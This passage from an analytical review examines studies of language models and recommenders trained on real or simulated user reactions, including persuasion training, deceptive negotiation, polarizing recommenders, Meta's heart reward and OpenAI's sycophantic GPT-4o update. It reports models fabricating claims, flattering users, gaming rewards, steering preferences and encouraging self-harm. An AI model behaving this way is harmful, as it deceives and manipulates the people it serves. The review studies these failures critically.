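Such a balanced sample is too small to tell us much about faults that occur in 1% or 2% of texts. If the misrepresentation probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would raise about 10 false alarms in 1,024, as many as it flagged in total for untrained Qwen. Ten honest examples are too few to detect an error rate that low. A constant false alarm rate would at least affect the trained and untrained texts equally. But if training made the writing more emphatic, and GPT-4o tends to be suspicious of emphatic writing, the count would rise without any increase in false claims.

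How far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth may be a better measure of deception than the number of false statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with human ratings. The belief measure had a correlation of 0.79 with those ratings, compared with 0.61 for the number of falsehoods. El and Zou could have measured something similar by asking the simulated shoppers what they thought the watch case was made of.

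### The human check

A commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, calls the small set of simulated characters a significant limitation. El and Zou did test one of their models on people. They showed 40 participants recruited online pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, in random order, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. After excluding two people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices covering 49 products.

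People preferred the trained model's description in 520 cases, or 56.2%. In simulation, the trained model had won a similar share of contests against the untrained version, 55.9%. The reported p-value of about 0.00016 assumes that every choice was independent, but 19 people judged each pair of descriptions and each person judged about 24 pairs. If two answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and the p-value to about 0.02. The preference is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests.

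The persuasive gain carried over to people, at least for hypothetical purchases, but the test does not show that the trained model harmed them. Participants spent no money and never learned whether a description was accurate, and El and Zou did not measure what participants came to believe.

Misrepresentation is also unlikely to explain much of the preference. The human result matches the simulated gain of Llama with text feedback, and the probe flagged 2.6% of that model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49. In the simulation, the same model gained the equivalent of about 61 extra wins in 1,024 contests, while misrepresentation increased by three pitches. Unless the probe missed many misrepresentations, most of what the model learned must have been some other way of writing attractive descriptions, such as a livelier style. The "bargain" in the title therefore looks avoidable, since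 a seller who rejected the few flagged pitches would keep nearly all of the gain. The case is weaker for Qwen, which wrote 32 more posts with unsourced numbers and gained about 77 extra wins.

El and Zou expect that real users might punish fabrication more than the simulated ones did, because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also point out that an AI assistant may soon read product descriptions on a shopper's behalf. Training against a simulated customer would then closely match actual use, and it would matter less whether the simulated customer's choices resemble people's.

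### Later experiments with competing models

The small effects may partly reflect mild training. Wei and colleagues' courtroom models, trained to shift a juror's belief, came to fabricate evidence far more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examined lying more closely, but reports that training customer-service models in the company's favour did not significantly increase how often they lied, while training that favoured honesty significantly reduced it. The study trained only a few models on modest amounts of data, so it could easily have missed increases as small as most of El and Zou's. In one version, training made lies succeed more often without clearly making them more frequent, a change that a count of false statements would miss.

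Bargaining allows a more direct test of whether competition leaves everyone worse off. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer model and a seller model haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price it will pay, and the seller has a minimum it will accept. For up to six rounds, each sends a message and a price, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price reaches the seller's. The buyer's maximum is always above the seller's minimum, so every failed negotiation is a missed trade that could have benefited both.

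Even without training, the models misled each other. One seller that would have profited from any price above $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. A judging model rated the side that knew both sides' price limits at 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means misleading but technically true. Yet when only the seller knew both limits, sellers played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 29% of the available gain and buyers got 70%, the reverse of what game theory predicts.

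Reinforcement learning on profit made the models better negotiators and less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained both sides together, the models bargained aggressively instead of settling on a cooperative compromise. The seller did better than the buyer, and their combined gain fell below that of the untrained models. Since the combined gain depends only on whether the two sides reach a deal, more deals must have failed. This kind of loss could not occur in El and Zou's contests, because one of the two texts always wins.

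A model can also adapt to competition without further training. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let models bidding for service contracts rewrite their own instructions after a bidding session. In a setting that permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% with a single revision, and it made more deceptive claims. The services it could provide stayed the same, so the improvement came from how it presented them. Before the revision, it made at least one false claim in 94% of single-turn sessions, far above the rates in El and Zou's experiment, where the models were told to stay faithful to a source.

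*Agent Bazaar* (2026), however, shows that training a model for a market need not make it behave worse overall. In one of the paper's simulated markets, a seller posts fraudulent listings under many names, and in another, firms undercut each other until the market collapses. A nine-billion-parameter model trained in this environment by reinforcement learning scored 0.79 on a measure that combines profit, stability, integrity and welfare, higher than any other model in the comparison. A combined score can, however, hide a weakness in one component. The model's opponents during training all used a fixed base model, so it remains unclear how it would fare against rivals that keep adapting.

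## Recommender systems that shift what simulated users want

El and Zou's models only had to win a single choice. A system that serves the same person repeatedly can also gain by changing what the person wants, so that later choices become easier to win. Researchers have studied preference shifts for longer than other forms of steering, mostly in recommender systems, which choose content but do not write it. The main experiments used simulated users, whose tastes were programmed to change in response to the content they saw. The experiments are therefore good evidence of which training methods exploit changeable tastes, but not of how easily real people's tastes change.

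### Why a preference shift needs time to pay off

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two items. Item A earns 0.6 every time and doesn't change the user's taste. Item B earns 0.4 the first time but shifts the user's taste, so it earns 0.9 every time after that. A recommender trained to maximize earnings over one step will show A, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. Over two steps, showing A twice earns 1.2 and showing B twice earns 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so a recommender trained on that horizon will show B. Over n steps, B's lead is 0.3n − 0.5, which grows as the horizon gets longer.

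Many methods have no sharp cutoff and count each step γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Showing A every time is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) in total, and showing B every time is worth 0.4 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ), so showing B is better when γ exceeds 0.4.

In their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any the system could earn without it, switching is optimal over a long enough horizon. The example meets this condition because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

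A short horizon does not fully protect users, though. A misleading headline wins a click immediately but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A method that optimizes only the next step rewards the headline, while one with a longer horizon also counts the clicks lost later. This is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### When selection lengthens the horizon

It is also hard to ensure that a system has a short horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training can favour long-term influence even when every learner optimises only its immediate reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its readers'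 interests or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

In one test, an action lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next round's by a full point, much like showing item B. The learners were set to maximize only the current round's reward, and with ordinary training they almost never settled on the action. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that had recently taken the action were collecting the extra point, so they scored well and the method copied them. In large populations, the action often became common.

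One-step learning sometimes went wrong even without this selection. In three of five runs, a simple learner that estimated each action's average reward kept taking the reward-sacrificing action 80% to 90% of the time. The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose that B's higher payoff lasts only until the next recommendation, and that the learner does not track the user's taste. If it shows B 90% of the time, B usually follows B and earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, which beats A's 0.6. If it shows B only 10% of the time, B's average is 0.45, which is worse than A's. A learner that starts out showing B often enough may therefore never detect the sacrifice.

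Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. In 20 runs with matched starting conditions, recommenders trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than those trained the ordinary way, but they changed readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. At accuracies below 60%, they caused less change than the ordinary recommenders.

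As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its actions went to another learner. This mostly worked in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

A company could recreate these conditions by accident. It might train a chatbot on immediate ratings, then test several versions for a month and keep the one with the most active users. This selection can favour a version that influences users slowly, even though the ratings did not reward slow influence.

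### Polarizing users first and pleasing them later

A recommender with a long horizon can learn such influence directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained one to maximize clicks over a sequence of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing simulated user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers programmed each post from the opposing side to raise the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

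The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for partisan users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to posts from the user's own side, which now got more clicks than they would have at the start. It used the same strategy with four partisan users not included in training. It showed mostly centrist posts to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

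A rough calculation shows why the plan increases total clicks. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing post at the start loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing posts follow, total clicks rise as long as the first post raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 2 percentage points.

Even so, the polarizing plan earned a reward similar to that of a crude alternative, in which the recommender chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because training consistently produced the polarizing plan although a safer one was almost as good. The result also suggests that a company could rule out the polarizing plan and lose few clicks, at least in this simulation.

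### Estimating the shift and penalizing it

In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender as their baseline, and they call the changes in users' preferences under it "natural preference shifts". They say the ideal comparison would be with a user who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect such data.

To forecast how a new recommender would change users' tastes, the researchers trained a model on the recommendations and choices of simulated users. The model estimates a user's current tastes from their earlier choices, then uses those tastes to predict their next choice. The data do not record tastes, so the researchers assumed a rule for how tastes lead to choices, which let the model learn the tastes that best explained users' choices. To make a forecast, the model simulates a choice from the new recommender's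 list, adds it to the user's history and repeats.

The simulated users' tastes gradually shifted towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Long-horizon reinforcement learning drove users towards one of these tastes, and one-step training did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

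Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users chose in three ways: by the user's current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. Ordinary training maximized only the current value, which represents engagement. Penalized training maximized the sum of all three, so it lost reward when users chose items that they would not otherwise have liked. The results, when the researchers trained directly on the simulated users, were:

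| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its users got nothing of value as judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree, especially since ordinary one-step training produced more engagement (5.71) than penalized training. Penalized training was bound to do well on the other two measures because it maximized them. The table is therefore better evidence of how much the penalty reduces engagement than of how much it helps users.

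When the researchers trained on the forecasting model instead, the penalty reduced engagement by only 14%. But the model overestimated the value of the most harmful system, the ordinary long-horizon recommender. Judged by users' natural tastes, the forecast value was 2.05, while the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalized system higher.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that users closely follow even random recommendations, so tastes formed under a random baseline are not free of influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift preferences at each step and in total, also relative to a baseline. Extra engagement cannot outweigh a limit as it can a penalty, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and the appropriate choice depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

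### Which preferences should count

A baseline helps measure how far preferences have moved, but not whether the change was bad. In the toy example, showing item A twice doesn't change the user's taste, so it is worth 1.2 by their initial taste, their taste at each moment or their final taste. Showing B twice is worth 0.8 by their initial taste, 1.3 by their taste at each moment and 1.8 by their final taste. A is therefore better by the first standard, and B is better by the other two. These values aren't enough to determine which standard is right. Many people would call the change an education if B were classical music, but would probably call it harm if B were videos of slot machines.

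Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between them. If no single way for the system to behave is best under all of these functions, somebody has to decide which ones count. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an assistant that serves his initial ambition would make him miserable.

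The paper compares eight standards, each with an objection:

| Standard | Reason for using it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | People often judge better in retrospect | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial preferences | Changing preferences should bring no advantage | Locks in views the person might outgrow, and can still change people, as with Derek |
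| Preferences that would have developed without the system | People can still change naturally | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Preferences at each moment, with any departure from natural development forbidden | Rules out influence on preferences | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system cannot plan to change people | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
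| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Good preferences should guide the system | Somebody has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change people |
| Every set of preferences the person could have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | No version of the person ends up worse off | Often only inaction qualifies |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use preferences at each moment, because clicks reflect what users want when they click. Standard training on human ratings of chatbot replies is closer to using final preferences, since people rate a reply after it may have influenced them. A short horizon then gives less protection against steering. If the user rates item B after their taste has shifted, B scores 0.9 immediately, and even a one-step learner picks it over A. Hindsight feedback has the same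 problem when preferences change, because it assumes they are fixed.

Training chatbots to satisfy users' initial preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences may encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the chatbot's model of his preferences later may not help, because he may still endorse the patterns. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, supports training models on individual preferences but counts this kind of lock-in among the risks.

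Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between building systems so cautious that they may do little and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another without settling that question.

### The missing experiment with a language model

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to show a language model trained on user outcomes changing what people want, rather than just what they believe or choose on one occasion. Wei and colleagues rewarded their courtroom models for changing a juror's belief. Williams and colleagues' thumbs-up experiment included nudges towards risky acts, but it measured whether users went ahead with them, not whether their wants had changed.

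Some recent studies train models to follow preferences that change for reasons other than the model's influence. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a Qwen model learned from users' replies over 1,500 interactions while the researchers introduced three stylistic preferences in turn. The model picked up each new preference without forgetting the earlier ones. The researchers decided what the users wanted and when, so the result shows how a model adapts to users but doesn't test whether it changes them.

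Studies of recommenders that use language models often measure satisfaction or variety instead of preferences. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) measured how satisfied simulated users were over sessions of up to 20 interactions, and *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measured the variety of content simulated users saw. Neither measure can show whether the recommender changed users' preferences or matched the ones they already had.

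Real viewing data can be just as ambiguous. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) compared an existing recommender with a version that also used interest profiles written by a language model, and concluded that the profiles turned chance discoveries into lasting interests. But the system also revived old interests that viewers had neglected, so continued viewing does not show that the system created new interests.

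A study with people could measure preference shifts more directly than a simulation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed participants through 20 daily sessions and examined how their preferences depended on how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with them. The researchers controlled this tendency by adjusting the model's internal activity, not by training it on user outcomes.

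A similar study could randomly assign people to a chatbot from before or after such training and offer everyone the same set of choices at the start and end. The group with the earlier chatbot would show how much choices change without the training, a more realistic baseline than random recommendations. *Constructive Alignment* also suggests comparing choices in a fixed situation when researchers cannot observe preferences directly.

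## Chatbots trained on real users' reactions at Meta and OpenAI

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on simulated users, but Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on real users' reactions and published accounts of the results. At Meta, rewarding a chatbot for users' heart emojis made it more effusive, and at the reward's highest setting the chatbot also said goodbye for no reason. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several rewards. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Both chatbots moved towards pleasing people, but neither account compares harm among users with harm in a control group.

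### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether people were still using the chatbot in their second week.

The researchers trained their reward model, a Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on a million replies from real conversations. The model reads each reply together with up to ten earlier turns. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, though most people who left none presumably had no strong opinion of the reply.

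The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. But the two replies in each comparison came from different conversations, so the model could do well partly by recognizing when people send hearts. Hearts are more common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often send one to end a conversation warmly. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

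It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering these examples out of the data barely helped. The researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

The chatbot was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score combined a reward that predicted which replies annotators would find more helpful, weighted 0.7, with a safety reward, weighted 0.3, and the heart reward. Three versions of the chatbot were trained, with heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The other two weights stayed the same, so adding hearts reduced their share of the total. At the highest setting, hearts made up 23% of the total weight (0.3/1.3).

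### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The results, together with the researchers' tests on fixed sets of prompts, were:

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
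| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The larger increase is far beyond what chance would produce, but the smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, and one user can leave many hearts.

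The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. For example, when a user said thanks, the original chatbot wished them a wonderful day, while a higher-scoring reply wished them a day full of joy, love and positivity.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. People send hearts as they leave, so goodbyes tend to get hearts whether or not users like the goodbye itself. From this, the chatbot learned to end conversations before users had finished. The version trained with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

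The goodbyes can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If a reply with "bye" remains twice as likely to receive a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% increases the total number of hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, and the warmer tone is the obvious candidate.

### What the hearts cost

Han and colleagues found that the heart reward was generally correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety. Yet helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. They attribute this drop to a limited optimization budget, where optimizing more for hearts left less for the other goals. The correlation may also have weakened as training moved the chatbot away from its usual replies. For example, a warm, useful answer may get more hearts than a curt one, but adding more exclamation marks might attract hearts without making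 the answer more useful.

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs of replies, and it assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the published scores are still on that scale, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply to the highest-weight version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the lower weight. The paper's claim to have maintained helpfulness is therefore fair for the version that gained 9.7% more hearts, but less so for the one that gained 28%.

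Safety violations increased by a little over one percentage point in both versions. In the version with the lower weight, needless refusals fell by about as much, so it may simply have refused less often, whether or not a refusal was appropriate.

A more serious limitation is that each reward had its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored replies to adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers, while the heart reward scored replies to prompts from ordinary use. A chatbot trained this way could learn to refuse an obviously harmful request but still indulge a lonely user in conversation, and the safety violations in the table would not reflect this. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they added public safety data to their simulated therapy training.

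Han and colleagues suggest granting the heart reward only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores together. The helpfulness model should give a low score to a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. It might not do the same for flattery, since annotators can like it too.

### What Meta's test could not detect

Han and colleagues divided the live results by the purpose of the conversation and found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some vulnerable people surely have such conversations, but an ordinary person is also most likely to enjoy a warmer tone in them, so the increases are not evidence of exploitation. The researchers did not measure deception, compare vulnerable users with others or track anyone's later welfare.

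The study also can't rule out that the chatbot singled out some users. The 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. If 2% of the replies had gone to gameable users, an increase in the heart rate on those 20,000 replies from 0.1% to 1.5% could account for all the extra hearts. A slight increase across all users would give the same total. The change in tone suggests that much of the effect was broad, but a small part of it could still have been targeted. The reward model could read ten turns of conversation, so it had access to some of the cues that would make targeting possible.

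Meta could have tested for this by giving the three versions pairs of prompts that differed only in how dependent the user sounded. Jiang and colleagues later used a similar method with customers short of money.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is much better known but less well documented. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI combined several changes to it in one update. The changes, which included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a further reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

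Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. An A/B test with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone. None of the required tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users liked it.

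*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees said that, among the versions that went to users, people preferred the replies of one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and to validate people.

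OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints followed over the weekend. *OpenAI pulls 'annoying' and 'sycophantic' ChatGPT version* (Stewart, Linford and Ronald, 2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and starting a spiritual journey, and got the reply "I am so proud of you." Another user claimed to have sacrificed several animals to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that the user had made a clear choice that revealed their values. Such screenshots cannot show how often the model replied this way, or whether the previous version would have given better replies to the same messages.

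Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and on Tuesday it announced the withdrawal.

OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering, though less so than the version it had withdrawn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

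### What OpenAI has said about the cause

OpenAI gave its first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day it announced the withdrawal. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said its early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy, and that together they had weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping it in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

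An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary reward, and the flattering reply scores 2 points more on predicted thumbs-up ratings. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply's advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, so training favours honesty. If a better memory then makes the flattery more personal and doubles its lead in ratings, the advantage becomes 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, and training favours flattery. With the better memory but no thumbs-up reward, the honest reply would still have been 1 point ahead.

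This account fits the simulated experiments, but OpenAI has not demonstrated it. Neither post gives the reward weights or a sycophancy score for any version of the model. Neither reports the direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward, keep everything else the same, and see whether the flattery disappears. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they do not say how the teams reached that conclusion.

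The flattery in GG also means that a reward introduced in the April update cannot be the whole cause. Earlier training on user preferences may have contributed. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons. ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. People involved in the training told the reporters that OpenAI called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

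Because the same person judges both replies, such a comparison avoids one weakness of simulated thumbs-up training, in which honest answers to hard-to-please users got a thumbs-down. The feedback is still immediate, however. According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued because the model did well with users.

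### Selecting the version that people return to

Users' reactions shaped the update through selection as well as training. OpenAI chose among finished versions, and HH stood out partly for its daily return rate. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this kind of selection can favour behaviour that the training reward would not.

Picking the best of a handful of versions optimizes a chatbot much less strongly than thousands of training updates do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how large the difference in return visits was, so it is unclear how much selection contributed to the flattery.

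The contrast between Meta and OpenAI suggests that the choice of reaction matters a great deal. Meta's users gave hearts as they left, and the chatbots trained on those hearts ended conversations early and asked fewer questions. OpenAI's HH, which users returned to more often, tended to prolong conversations. Neither company wanted the behaviour it got, and a single rule about engagement would not have predicted both.

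It is unclear why test users liked HH while many others hated it in public. The people who complained online may have been an unrepresentative minority. Or praise may be pleasant in the first few conversations and irritating later, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Some users also want the affirmation, including some Reddit users dealing with trauma or isolation, as Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. An average from an A/B test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

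### Reports of harm and legal claims

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for the method.

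These cases are evidence of dangerous replies, but weak evidence about the April update, which was available for only about four days. Raine's conversations about suicide began before it, and many of the other crises happened during the following spring and summer, when people were using other versions. The reporters also had no comparison group, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis even if they had used a different chatbot or none at all.

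After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without the same figures for earlier models, it is unclear whether training on user reactions raised these shares. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That is more than the 2% of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' smallest group, but people prone to delusions will not necessarily reward harmful replies.

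At the end of November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from Raine's parents. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported in July 2026 that their case would put chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Lawyers for victims allege that engagement and long conversations took priority over safety in GPT-4o, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was still improving ChatGPT's training to recognize distress. In a later filing, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions. These are plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

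In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A subpoena is a step in an investigation and establishes nothing about the company's conduct, but it could uncover the reward weights and test results that OpenAI's posts leave out.

### Why the real cases look milder than the simulations

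Nothing in Meta's results resembles the simulated therapy chatbot that recommended heroin to a recovering addict. The reply to the user who had stopped taking medication comes closer, since Williams and colleagues' risky-action chatbot also played down the danger of skipping a dose. The set-ups differed in ways that could account for much of the gap:

| | Simulated thumbs-up training | Meta's heart training | OpenAI's April update |
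|---|---|---|---|
| Who reacted | Language models | Users of Meta AI | Users of ChatGPT |
| Competing rewards | None in the main runs | Helpfulness and safety | Several, with unpublished weights |
| Main change in behaviour | Encouraging harm, deceiving users | Effusive tone, needless goodbyes | Flattery, validation of doubts and anger |
| Check for harm to users | A model read the transcripts | Safety test on adversarial prompts | Safety tests, none of them for sycophancy |

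Competing rewards are probably the most important difference. In the main simulation runs, once the chatbot had found a harmful reply that users liked, nothing lowered that reply's score. Meta's helpfulness reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model would both have discouraged large changes. According to OpenAI, flattery increased when the primary reward lost influence, which also suggests that competing rewards matter.

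Meta's chatbots also had fewer opportunities to learn extreme behaviour. Training used only four replies to each prompt, so a rare harmful reply would seldom have appeared and been reinforced. The heart reward was based on users' reactions in past conversations with ordinary versions of the chatbot, which would have contained few such replies, whereas the simulated raters scored each new and more extreme reply as it appeared. A company that keeps retraining on fresh reactions would be closer to the simulation.

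Unlike simulated users, most real users would presumably not reward encouragement to relapse, and they can complain in public, as ChatGPT's users did. Public complaints protect only against behaviour that many people notice. The flattery in HH was obvious enough for users to mock it within two days, but a chatbot that misled one user in fifty might attract no attention.

The effects also appear mild partly because of what Meta's researchers measured. They checked for changes in tone and for unsafe replies to adversarial prompts, so they would have missed bad relationship advice written in an affectionate tone.

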